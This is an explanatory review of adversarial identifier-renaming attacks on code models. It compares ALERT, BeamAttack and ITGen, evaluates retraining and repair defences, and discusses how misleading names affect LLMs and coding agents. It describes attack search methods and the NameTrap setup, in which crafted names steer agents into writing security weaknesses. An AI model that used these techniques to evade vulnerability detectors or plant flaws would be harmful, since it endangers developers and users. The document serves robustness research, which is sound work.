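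For this to work, the attack has to represent each renamed program as numbers. ITGen uses a vector of bits, where a bit might record, for example, whether a certain variable has a certain new name. Each program is then a point, and the attack can move from any point to any other instead of fixing names one variable at a time. In the example, it could test `start` and `end` separately, find that both lower the confidence, and then try them together. Greedy search would never try that pair because it has already kept `first`.

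According to *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, ITGen's statistical model uses a technique called automatic relevance determination. In its usual form, the similarity between two points $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{2\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where the attack estimates a separate scale $\ell_i$ for each bit from the data. A small $\ell_i$ means that changing bit $i$ tends to change the victim's answer a good deal. In effect, the attack learns which names matter while it is testing them, so it can manage without a separate ranking stage. ITGen also uses a sampling method (a determinantal point process) that favours varied sets of candidates, so that it doesn't spend a batch of queries on near-duplicates.

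Huang and colleagues tested ITGen on nine victim models and report that its success rate was on average 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's. These gains are presumably relative, so if ALERT succeeded 20% of the time, ITGen would succeed about 30% of the time.

### ALERT, BeamAttack and ITGen under one setup

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, a more recent paper by a different team, compares all three attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, using each attack's official code and default settings. ITGen's public code covers only clone detection, so only that task has results for all three attacks.

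| Attack | Clone detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| ITGen | 20.65% | not run |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 48.44% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | 37.26% |

ITGen came first, as Huang and colleagues found, but its relative lead over ALERT was about 16% instead of 48%. Although its search is more sophisticated, ITGen also needed fewer queries and less running time than either of the others. Strike, which also has a language model rewrite parts of the program, reached 35.50% on the same task.

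BeamAttack did worse than ALERT on both tasks. Huang and colleagues' averages also suggest that ALERT was ahead, since ITGen improved on BeamAttack by more than on ALERT. BeamAttack has beaten ALERT only in the paper by Du and colleagues that introduced BeamAttack.

One reason for the disagreement may be that ALERT's results vary between teams. Its success rate against a CodeGPT clone detector was 6.59% in Du and colleagues' tests and 12.49% in the 2026 comparison, although the two detectors score the same 96.52% on the standard test and may well be the same model. Against CodeBERT, Du and colleagues measured 14.48% for ALERT, while Yang and colleagues had measured 27.79%. These roughly twofold differences are larger than the gap between ITGen and ALERT, or between greedy search and any search that takes more computation in the benchmark's averages.

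## Does retraining on renamed programs protect the model?

*Adversarial fine-tuning* adds the renamed programs that fooled a model to its training data, with their correct labels. This should teach the model that renaming variables doesn't change the label. In most published tests, the retrained model does well on the renamed programs that fooled it before, but a new attack can often find others that fool it.

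Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the programs in each victim model's training set, skipping those that the model already got wrong or that had no local variables. For each remaining program they kept one renamed version. This was the first one that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that lowered its confidence most. They then fine-tuned the victim on the original training set $D$ and the renamed versions together. With the usual training loss, this means minimising

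$$-\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log M(x)[y] \;-\; \sum_{(x,y) \in D'} \log M(x')[y],$$

where $D'$ is the part of the training set that they attacked and $x'$ is the renamed version of $x$. The model $M$ changes throughout this training, but the renamed programs stay the same.

### Old programs or a fresh attack

A tester can evaluate the retrained model by giving it the renamed programs that fooled the original, or by attacking it from scratch. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, call these static and targeted evaluation, and note that some papers on text don't specify which they used.

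Yang and colleagues tested the retrained models on renamed programs saved from their earlier attack on the test set. These programs had all fooled the original models, which therefore scored 0% on them. After retraining, CodeBERT classified 87.59% correctly on average over three tasks, and GraphCodeBERT 92.32%. The gains were smaller on programs from MHM-NS, at 67.89% for CodeBERT and 75.93% for GraphCodeBERT, although that attack chooses from the same candidate names.

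A baseline of 0% is misleading because the programs were chosen for fooling this model, and almost any other model would do better on them. Si and colleagues measured this effect on film reviews. They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 3.48%, then fine-tuned BERT again on only the original reviews with a new random seed. The new model scored 76.64% on the old altered reviews, but only 1.64% when TextFooler attacked it directly. On a dataset of shorter reviews, a new seed raised accuracy on the old altered reviews from 5.66% to about 45%, again with no real gain against a fresh attack.

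ALERT's result needs the same control, a CodeBERT fine-tuned again without the renamed programs. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 87.59% comes from training on them. Chance matters too, because vulnerability and clone detection have only two labels, so random guessing would get half of the old programs right. The 87.36% on authorship, which has 66 labels, is much harder to reach by chance.

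A developer can still test on old programs to check whether known failures are fixed, but this doesn't show how the model would hold up against an attacker, who can look for new names.

### Fresh attacks on ALERT's hardened models

Zhang and colleagues used RNNS and MHM to attack the three CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had hardened. The table compares the attacks' success rates with those against undefended CodeBERT models.

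| Task | RNNS: undefended | RNNS: hardened | MHM: undefended | MHM: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 46.50% | 12.90% | 39.66% | 28.17% |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39% | 51.88% | 64.70% | 43.26% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% | 95.37% | 50.51% | 92.23% |

Retraining on renamed programs helped on clone detection and apparently on authorship, but the retrained vulnerability detector was much easier to fool than the original. RNNS also needed 282 queries per function against the retrained detector, compared with 588 against the original.

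The undefended and hardened models may not have the same starting point. They probably do for clone and vulnerability detection, where the two papers' CodeBERT accuracies match. For authorship attribution, the accuracies are 82.57% and 90.35%, so the models are different, and some of the 21-point fall may have nothing to do with hardening. But ALERT fooled the two about equally often (34.98% and 35.78%), which suggests that the difference between them does not explain the whole fall. The hardened authorship model is public as soarsmu's *CodeBERT Adversarial Finetuned Authorship Attribution*, so a direct comparison would need only the model that Yang and colleagues started from.

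ASR is calculated only on programs the model classifies correctly, and retraining also changes which programs those are. Zhang and colleagues don't report the hardened models' accuracy on ordinary programs, but that change is unlikely to explain a rise in ASR of 26 points for RNNS and 42 for MHM.

### Why would retraining make a model easier to fool?

One possible cause is that the hardened model was retrained only on ALERT's names, while RNNS and MHM use others. This could explain why hardening failed to help, but not why it made the model worse. On clone detection, however, hardening did protect against both attacks.

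*XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on AI coding assistants, gives another reason to doubt this explanation. It repeats ALERT's procedure on the same vulnerability task, but uses one renaming attack, GCGS, both to produce the training programs and to test the retrained models.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18% | 99.35% | 259 | 57 |
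| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11% | 99.93% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76% | 87.42% | 177 | 444 |

The two rises may be due to chance, as the paper acknowledges, because success rates before retraining varied by about six points between runs. Even so, retraining gave CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT no visible protection against the attack that supplied their retraining programs. CodeT5+, a later version of CodeT5, became somewhat harder to fool, but the attack still succeeded on most functions.

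The model may also learn a new shortcut from the renamed programs. Suppose that renaming a variable to `queue` makes a vulnerable function look safe. Adversarial fine-tuning adds the renamed function to the training data with the label "vulnerable". The model could learn to ignore the name, but it could also learn to treat `queue` as a sign of a vulnerability, which would let an attacker use `queue` to make a safe function look vulnerable. This would be most likely on Devign, where a model with 64% accuracy has few better features to rely on. This is a guess, but a tester could check it by counting how often the names that fool the retrained model appeared in its training data with the opposite label.

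The fixed set of training programs may also be to blame. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), a simple classifier (logistic regression) was far more vulnerable to fresh attacks when it was trained on a fixed set of adversarial copies than when new copies were generated against the current model during training. With the largest changes allowed, attacks succeeded 46.80% of the time after training on the fixed set and 2.37% after training on new copies. This result is only an analogy, because the attacks made small numerical changes to the inputs of a model unrelated to code.

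Generating new renamed programs throughout training would also take far more computation. At 500 queries per function, one pass over Devign's 21,854 training functions would need about 11 million queries.

### What the benchmark's retraining results measure

Wen and colleagues retrained their 12 victim models separately for each attack. They split the test data into two halves, mixed the successful renamed programs from one half with original programs for retraining, and kept the other half for evaluation. Their results table has three columns for each attack:

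- ΔAcc is the change in the model's accuracy.
- ΔASR is the change in how often renamed programs succeed, using old ones made to fool the original model.
- ASR* is the success rate of a fresh attack on the retrained model.

The next table averages these results over seven attacks, including ALERT, and over all models and tasks.

| Source of names | ASR before retraining | Old programs after | Fresh attack after |
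|---|---|---|---|
| Token-filtered | 46.3% | 22.8% | 37.1% |
| Code-filtered | 50.4% | 23.4% | 40.8% |

Wen and colleagues write that adversarial fine-tuning "significantly" improves robustness, by 26.94 percentage points with code-filtered names and 23.56 with token-filtered ones. Both figures come from programs renamed in earlier attacks. Against new attacks, robustness improves by only about nine points with either kind of name, and code-filtered names have almost no advantage.

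The average also hides large differences between tasks. These are the results for greedy search with token-filtered names:

| Task | ASR before | Fall on old programs | Fresh attack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 52.07% | 27.76 points | 47.42% |
| Clone detection | 15.16% | 8.69 points | 8.44% |
| Problem classification | 52.15% | 45.54 points | 37.80% |
| Vulnerability detection | 61.19% | 12.33 points | 62.43% |

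Retraining reduced the success rate of fresh greedy attacks on clone detection by 44%, the largest relative reduction among the four tasks. Clone detection was also the task on which ALERT's hardened model held up best against RNNS. Wen and colleagues call it the task most resistant to improvement because the attack success rate on old programs fell by the fewest points there, but that rate was already low before retraining.

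After retraining, greedy search and beam search both succeeded slightly more often on vulnerability detection, with beam search rising from 62.21% to 65.22%. Other attacks on that task succeeded less often. On authorship, the success rate of MHM with code-filtered names rose by about one point, or roughly one program. The "before" figures cover the whole test set and the "after" figures only half of it, so these small rises are better evidence that retraining failed to help than that it did harm. No attack's success rate rose by anything close to the 26 points that RNNS gained against ALERT's hardened model.

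The accuracy gains are suspiciously large. Retraining on successful renamings raised accuracy on vulnerability detection by 14 to 20 points, which would take the models from about 63% to around 80%. Undefended models in the other studies reach only 62% to 67% on Devign, and half the test set contains 1,366 functions. Overlap between the retraining and evaluation programs could explain the gains, although Wen and colleagues describe the halves as separate. If the programs did overlap, the attack success rates after retraining are probably too low as well, since a model should be harder to fool on programs it has memorised.

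Wen and colleagues suggest that retraining has limited effect because names are discrete, so learning about one name may teach the model little about another. If so, a tester can always find names that the model didn't learn well.

### Contrastive retraining

Zhang and colleagues tried a different kind of retraining with better results. They generated renamed programs with RNNS on the whole training set and used *contrastive* learning, which trains a model to give related inputs similar embeddings and unrelated inputs different ones. They don't print their formula, but a common version is

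$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z')/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z')/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(z,\,z_j)/\tau}},$$

where $z$ is the embedding of a program, $z'$ that of its renamed version, $z_j$ those of other programs, and $\tau$ a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when renaming hardly moves the embedding, so it targets the model's sensitivity to names more directly than an extra labelled example does.

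The table gives CodeBERT's accuracy and each attack's success rate before and after this retraining.

| Task | Accuracy | RNNS | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 82.57% → 90.62% | 73.39% → 19.81% | 64.70% → 23.58% | 34.98% → 14.28% |
| Vulnerability detection | 63.76% → 65.14% | 69.18% → 40.46% | 50.51% → 23.69% | 52.29% → 24.53% |
| Java250 | 96.91% → 97.63% | 75.12% → 19.67% | 74.03% → 6.65% | 50.50% → 42.91% |

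Every attack success rate fell, including those of the two attacks that supplied no training programs, and accuracy rose on all three tasks. This is the strongest evidence for retraining, and it includes the vulnerability task on which ALERT's recipe had failed. The evidence is weaker for ALERT on Java250, where its success rate fell by less than eight points while MHM's fell by 67.

The comparison with ALERT's hardened models doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the models were also trained on programs from different attacks. Fine-tuning on RNNS's programs without that loss would separate the two effects. On authorship attribution, some of the gain may come from a better-trained classifier, since Yang and colleagues' undefended CodeBERT was already about as accurate.

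### Protection against other attacks

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* tests whether retraining on one attack's programs helps against another's. It splits each test set in two, uses one part to produce training programs, and collects each attack's successful programs from the other part into a fixed test set. Because these test programs were generated before retraining, they can be used to compare sources of training data but can't show how often a new attack on the retrained model would succeed.

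On vulnerability detection, models retrained on programs from Strike, which changes a program's structure as well as its names, classified 68.62% of Strike's test programs correctly. Models retrained on programs from ALERT, which only changes names, classified 50.84% of them correctly, which is close to chance. Retraining on renamed programs alone evidently did little to prepare the models for structural changes.

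CodeGPT and CodeT5 classified more of ALERT's programs correctly after retraining on Strike's programs (68.93% and 65.70%) than after retraining on ALERT's own (58.08% and 58.85%). On clone detection, however, some models did best against one renaming attack after training on programs from another. CodeT5, for example, reached 97.08% on ITGen's programs after training on BeamAttack's. Retraining barely changed accuracy on unmodified programs.

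### Repairing the names instead

A developer can also clean up the victim model's input instead of retraining the model. Mu and colleagues trained EP-Shield, a language model with seven billion parameters, to detect unnatural names and replace them with names that fit the code. The training data were more than 50,000 naturalness ratings and 46,000 repaired programs, all from GPT-4, and included only repairs that restored the victim's correct answer. They report that EP-Shield defeats about 99% of attacks on clone detection, 95% on vulnerability detection and 90% on code summarization, and more than 85% of attacks of a kind absent from its training data.

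EP-Shield relies on attacks leaving unnatural names in the program, and GPT-4's ratings suggest that most current attacks do. Again, programs that an attacker prepared for the victim model alone are easier to stop. A harder test would be a new attack that runs every candidate through EP-Shield and the victim together, then keeps the names that survive the repair and still change the victim's answer.

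## What does a high success rate say about a model?

An attack success rate of 69% means that someone who searches for misleading names can overturn 69% of the model's correct answers. Ordinary renaming may overturn far fewer, because a programmer who renames a variable tries one new version of the program, while the attack may test hundreds and succeeds if any of them changes the model's answer.

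Suppose each possible renaming has a 1% chance of changing the model's answer, independently of the others. An attack that tries $n$ of them succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, or 8% for eight tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The model is equally sensitive to names in all three cases. Real attacks choose names better than this, but their ASR also depends on how many queries they may use.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the list of candidate names. Against Zhang and colleagues' GraphCodeBERT clone detector, ALERT succeeded on 10.40% of pairs and RNNS on 41.28%, or 48.16% without its limits on names. A developer who had run only ALERT might have called this model robust. A failed attack shows only that one search of one list found no renaming that worked, so ASR is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that some legal renaming would change.

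ASR also excludes every program that the model gets wrong, so a useless model can look robust. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports 14,858 functions under the more common of Devign's two labels, or 54% of the dataset. A detector that gave every function that label would be right about 54% of the time and have an ASR of zero, because no renaming could change its output.

Accuracy and ASR together give a better picture. If every program has a variable to rename, the share of all programs that the model classifies correctly even under attack is

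$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

The table applies this to Wen and colleagues' results for greedy search with token-filtered names.

| Victim model | Accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 63.98% | 54.58% | 29% |
| CodeT5, problem classification | 92.07% | 69.19% | 28% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 93.68% | 23.67% | 72% |
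| CodeT5, clone detection | 95.55% | 4.29% | 91% |

Under attack, the vulnerability detector and the problem classifier are equally accurate, although their ordinary accuracies are 28 points apart. The vulnerability detector then does much worse than a detector that always gives the same answer.

### How much can random names do?

Part of any ASR comes from programs on which almost any renaming would have worked. To measure that part, a tester needs a baseline that renames variables with little searching. Wen and colleagues' baseline, a random search that uses random strings, succeeded on 26.19% of programs on average. Greedy search with token-filtered names succeeded on 45.14% but used 30 times as many queries. If the benchmark's query counts are averages multiplied by 100, as they seem to be, random search needed about eight queries per program.

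The baseline varies enormously between victim models:

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 23.85% | 34.34% | 50.49% |
| Clone detection | 2.61% | 2.49% | 1.94% |
| Problem classification | 20.54% | 15.02% | 61.08% |
| Vulnerability detection | 17.11% | 31.07% | 53.73% |

On problem classification, random search overturned 61.08% of CodeT5's correct answers and greedy search overturned 69.19%. The high success rate there shows that the model is unstable, but it reveals little about which names mislead the model, since a handful of random strings works nearly as well. On clone detection, random search hardly ever succeeded, so nearly all of greedy search's successes depended on finding particular names.

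A baseline could measure how often everyday renaming causes errors if it used ordinary names, picked at random and tried a few times each, rather than random strings, which programmers don't use as names. Zhang and colleagues compare RNNS only with other attacks, so their results include no such baseline.

### Are correct answers on Devign near-ties?

The victim models in these two papers are only 62% to 67% accurate on Devign, where guessing would get about half right. An obvious explanation for the high ASRs is that, for many of their correct answers, the models score the two labels almost equally, so any small change to the code can flip the prediction.

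The relevant quantity is the *margin*, the probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong one. With two labels and a confidence of $p$ in the correct one, the margin is $2p - 1$. Accuracy does not measure the margin. Two detectors could both be 64% accurate, with one giving every answer a confidence of 0.55 and the other 0.95. A renaming that lowers confidence by 0.06 would overturn all of the first detector's correct answers and none of the second's.

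None of the attack papers here reports margins, but Rathnasuriya and Yang's study of confidence allows a rough check. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on Devign, where it was right on 63.32% of test functions. They then calculated Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between a confidence measure and the outcome $c$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score was 0.2441 when the measure was $p$, the probability of the predicted label, and 0.2750 when it was the margin, $2p - 1$. (The captions of their two tables of Brier scores appear to be swapped. These figures follow their text.)

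For a right answer, $(2p - 1 - c)^2$ is exactly four times $(p - c)^2$. Subtracting four times the first score from the second therefore cancels out the right answers. Each wrong answer leaves $1 - 4p$, so

$$0.2750 - 4 \times 0.2441 = 0.3668 \times (1 - 4\bar{p}),$$

where 0.3668 is the share of wrong answers and $\bar{p}$ is their average confidence. The solution is $\bar{p} \approx 0.73$. When this CodeBERT was wrong, it was on average 73% sure of itself.

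The same scores limit how many right answers can be near-ties. The wrong answers, with an average confidence of 0.73, contribute at least 0.194 to the first score, which leaves at most 0.050 for the right answers. A right answer with a confidence of 0.55 or less has a squared difference of at least $0.45^2 \approx 0.20$, so these near-ties can make up at most a quarter of all functions, or 39% of the right answers.

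RNNS succeeded on 69.18% of functions against Zhang and colleagues' CodeBERT, which has almost the same accuracy. If the two models have similar margins, at least 30 of those 69 percentage points came from predictions with confidence above 0.55. Near-ties may still explain much of the high ASR on Devign, but probably not all of it.

Some of the correct answers that an attack overturns may also have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer for some functions and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. If it is 64% accurate, it knows the answer for 28% of functions and guesses correctly on another 36%, so more than half of its correct answers are lucky. For a clone detector that is 94% accurate, only about 6% of correct answers would be lucky by the same calculation. Overturning a lucky guess doesn't show that renaming made the model stop understanding the function, because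 the model was already guessing.

Devign's labels may add to this. The functions labelled vulnerable came from security fixes, and a fix can change a function that was never vulnerable. If a model classifies such a function as vulnerable, the prediction counts as correct, and an attack that changes it to "safe" counts as a success.

Clone detection fits this account, with accuracy above 93% and low ASRs. Problem classification doesn't, because greedy search overturned 52% of the models' correct answers on average even though the models are 92% to 97% accurate. A model is unlikely to guess the right one of 250 labels by chance, so these successful attacks are better evidence that names influence models that have otherwise learned their task.

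### Does a renamed program still do the same thing?

A success counts against the model only if the renamed program behaves as before. ALERT's rules are meant to guarantee this without running anything, but they can check only the code that the attacker has. Devign contains single C functions, and a C function may depend on macros defined in another file. Here is an invented one:

```c
#define REQUIRE_BUF() if (!buf) return -1
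```

A function that uses the macro `REQUIRE_BUF()` needs a variable called `buf`, because the macro refers to it by name. If an attack renames `buf` to `data` throughout the function, the program no longer compiles. An attacker who sees only the function can't tell that this will happen. Such cases are probably uncommon, but counting them requires the rest of the project.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* acknowledges this limit. Because most of the benchmark code consists of isolated snippets, it doesn't claim that programs altered by its attack, Strike, are formally equivalent to the originals. Instead, it uses an automatic check for each kind of change. The renaming check looks for inconsistent changes and clashes with other names, and 99.58% of programs passed it, compared with 92.64% for the corresponding check on rewritten loops and conditions.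 Renaming is evidently one of the safer ways to alter a program, although the renaming check can't detect a macro in another file either.

The paper also reports running some programs before and after the attack, but only for vulnerability detection, for which it names Juliet, a collection of C test cases, as its dataset. About 88% of the eligible cases could be compiled and run with a clear result. Of those, more than 98% gave the same result after the attack, and excluding the cases whose result changed lowered Strike's ASR by only about one percentage point.

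It isn't entirely clear which programs these were. The paper's "Juliet" dataset has the same numbers of training, validation and test functions as Devign, and its CodeBERT has the same 63.76% accuracy as Zhang and colleagues' CodeBERT on Devign. Devign's functions don't come with Juliet's test files, so they couldn't have been run as the paper describes. Either the match is a mistake in the paper's table or the tests covered different programs from the attacks. Until this is resolved, the 98% figure is weak support for the validity of attacks on Devign.

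On authorship attribution, unchanged behaviour isn't enough, because names are part of the evidence for the correct label.

### Models that give only an answer

Chat models and coding agents often return only text, so the attacker can't see whether a failed renaming came close to changing the model's answer. Asking the same question many times gives only a rough estimate of the answer's probability. If that probability is near one half, 100 answers give a standard error of five percentage points. At that precision, an attack that needs 100 queries with exact probabilities would need 10,000, and it would still miss many of the small changes that guide the search.

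An attacker can instead find renamings that fool an open model and try them on another. Wen and colleagues tested this with CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. On average, between 24% and 33% of successful renamings also fooled a different model, depending on the attack and the source of names. Most successful renamings therefore exploited something particular to one fine-tuned model. The true share that transfers may be lower, because it's unclear from the definition whether it excludes programs that the second model already got wrong.

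They also tried renamed programs on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, using a sample of ten programs from the authorship task for each attack and source model. The test is now too old and too small to show much. Averaged over the three source models, success ranged from 7% for ALERT with token-filtered names to 42% for the genetic algorithm with code-filtered names.

The question was also different. The published prompt gives GPT-3.5 the original and renamed code together and asks whether the same author wrote both. GPT-3.5 could reasonably answer no because the names differ. The test also had no control with random names, so it can't separate the effect of an attack from that of any visible difference.

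### What misleading names do to coding agents

*NameTrap*, from October 2026, doesn't need probabilities. The attacker renames identifiers in a Python file with a missing section, which a coding agent later fills in. The attack succeeds if a security scanner then finds the weakness that the attacker wanted. This definition of success is very different from ASR on a classifier, because the agent writes new code and there is no correct label for the attack to change.

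Across six agents, names crafted for the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral names. All six agents ran the same model, a compressed version of Qwen-3.5 with 27 billion parameters, so this comparison reflects differences between agents more than differences between models. In a wider test of ten models in three of the agents, crafted names succeeded 22.3% of the time on average. A reminder to avoid security weaknesses lowered that average only to 19.2%.

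The study used only files that the agent had completed ten times without producing the target weakness, but this doesn't prove that the natural rate is zero. If an agent wrote the weakness into a file 10% of the time, the file would still pass all ten trials about 35% of the time. The 6.6% for neutral names may therefore be partly or wholly the agents' ordinary error rate. The 19-point gap between crafted and random names is better evidence that the names' meaning matters, since both versions started from the same files.

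A high attack success rate on a small classifier doesn't carry over to the setting *NameTrap* tests. The renaming attack from *XOXO* fooled CodeBERT on 93% of functions in vulnerability detection, but it produced the target weakness only 2.1% of the time in *NameTrap*'s tests.

### Renaming without a search

Most other recent tests of larger models rename identifiers without searching for the most harmful names. They measure something closer to the typical effect of renaming, so their results should be much lower than the same model's ASR.

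*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral names such as `var0` with misleading names taken from an unrelated program. In one test, a model had to choose which of two descriptions matched a piece of code. The wrong description was of the program that the misleading names came from.

| Names in the code | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
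|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.84% | 98.63% | 98.98% | 98.98% |
| Neutral | 81.35% | 98.63% | 98.63% | 98.98% |
| Misleading | 52.39% | 73.27% | 78.66% | 76.11% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with neutral names as with the originals, so they could evidently identify the right description from the rest of the code. With misleading names, they lost 20 to 25 points. These models are now old, and the test also renamed functions, which the greedy attacks usually leave alone.

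Names mattered much less when the answer was clear from the code. Shen and colleagues also asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in programs where nearby code settled the question. Renaming that variable changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test was milder because only one variable was renamed in each program, but it suggests that these models don't rely on names alone.

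*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports a limited effect for reasoning models as well. In its tests, accuracy stayed about the same as the baseline in the fifth of cases where the new names were furthest in meaning from the old ones. How far a new name is from the original apparently does little to predict how much it lowers accuracy.

Newer models can still repeat misleading names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. Those names can mislead anyone who reads the result, but keeping them doesn't show that the model misunderstood what the code does.

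*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested agents that work on whole projects. It rewrote the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, without changing what the code does. The share of problems that agents solved at the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the project and finding the right place to work, rather than editing or testing. The agents had apparently relied on familiar features of these projects to navigate them, which is a different weakness from misreading a function.

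A smaller test in *AgentXploit* (2026) shows why it helps to count gains as well as losses. AgentXploit is an automated system that looks for security flaws in AI agents. The test renamed functions, classes and variables in 20 cases, removed comments and moved files, then compared 60 pairs of runs. The system succeeded in 43 runs before the changes and 41 after, a fall from 71.7% to 68.3%. In four pairs, only the run before the changes succeeded, and in two, only the run after. An ASR would count the four losses out of 43, or 9.3%, and ignore the two gains. Since an agent's results vary from run to run, some of these differences might have appeared with the original code too.

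An average can also hide a few large failures. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models in two agent systems on 54 software problems. The damage from behaviour-preserving changes was concentrated in a small set of problems and depended on the agent system as well as the model. The paper treats its results as lower bounds because a different change might have done more harm. ASR is a lower bound for much the same reason.
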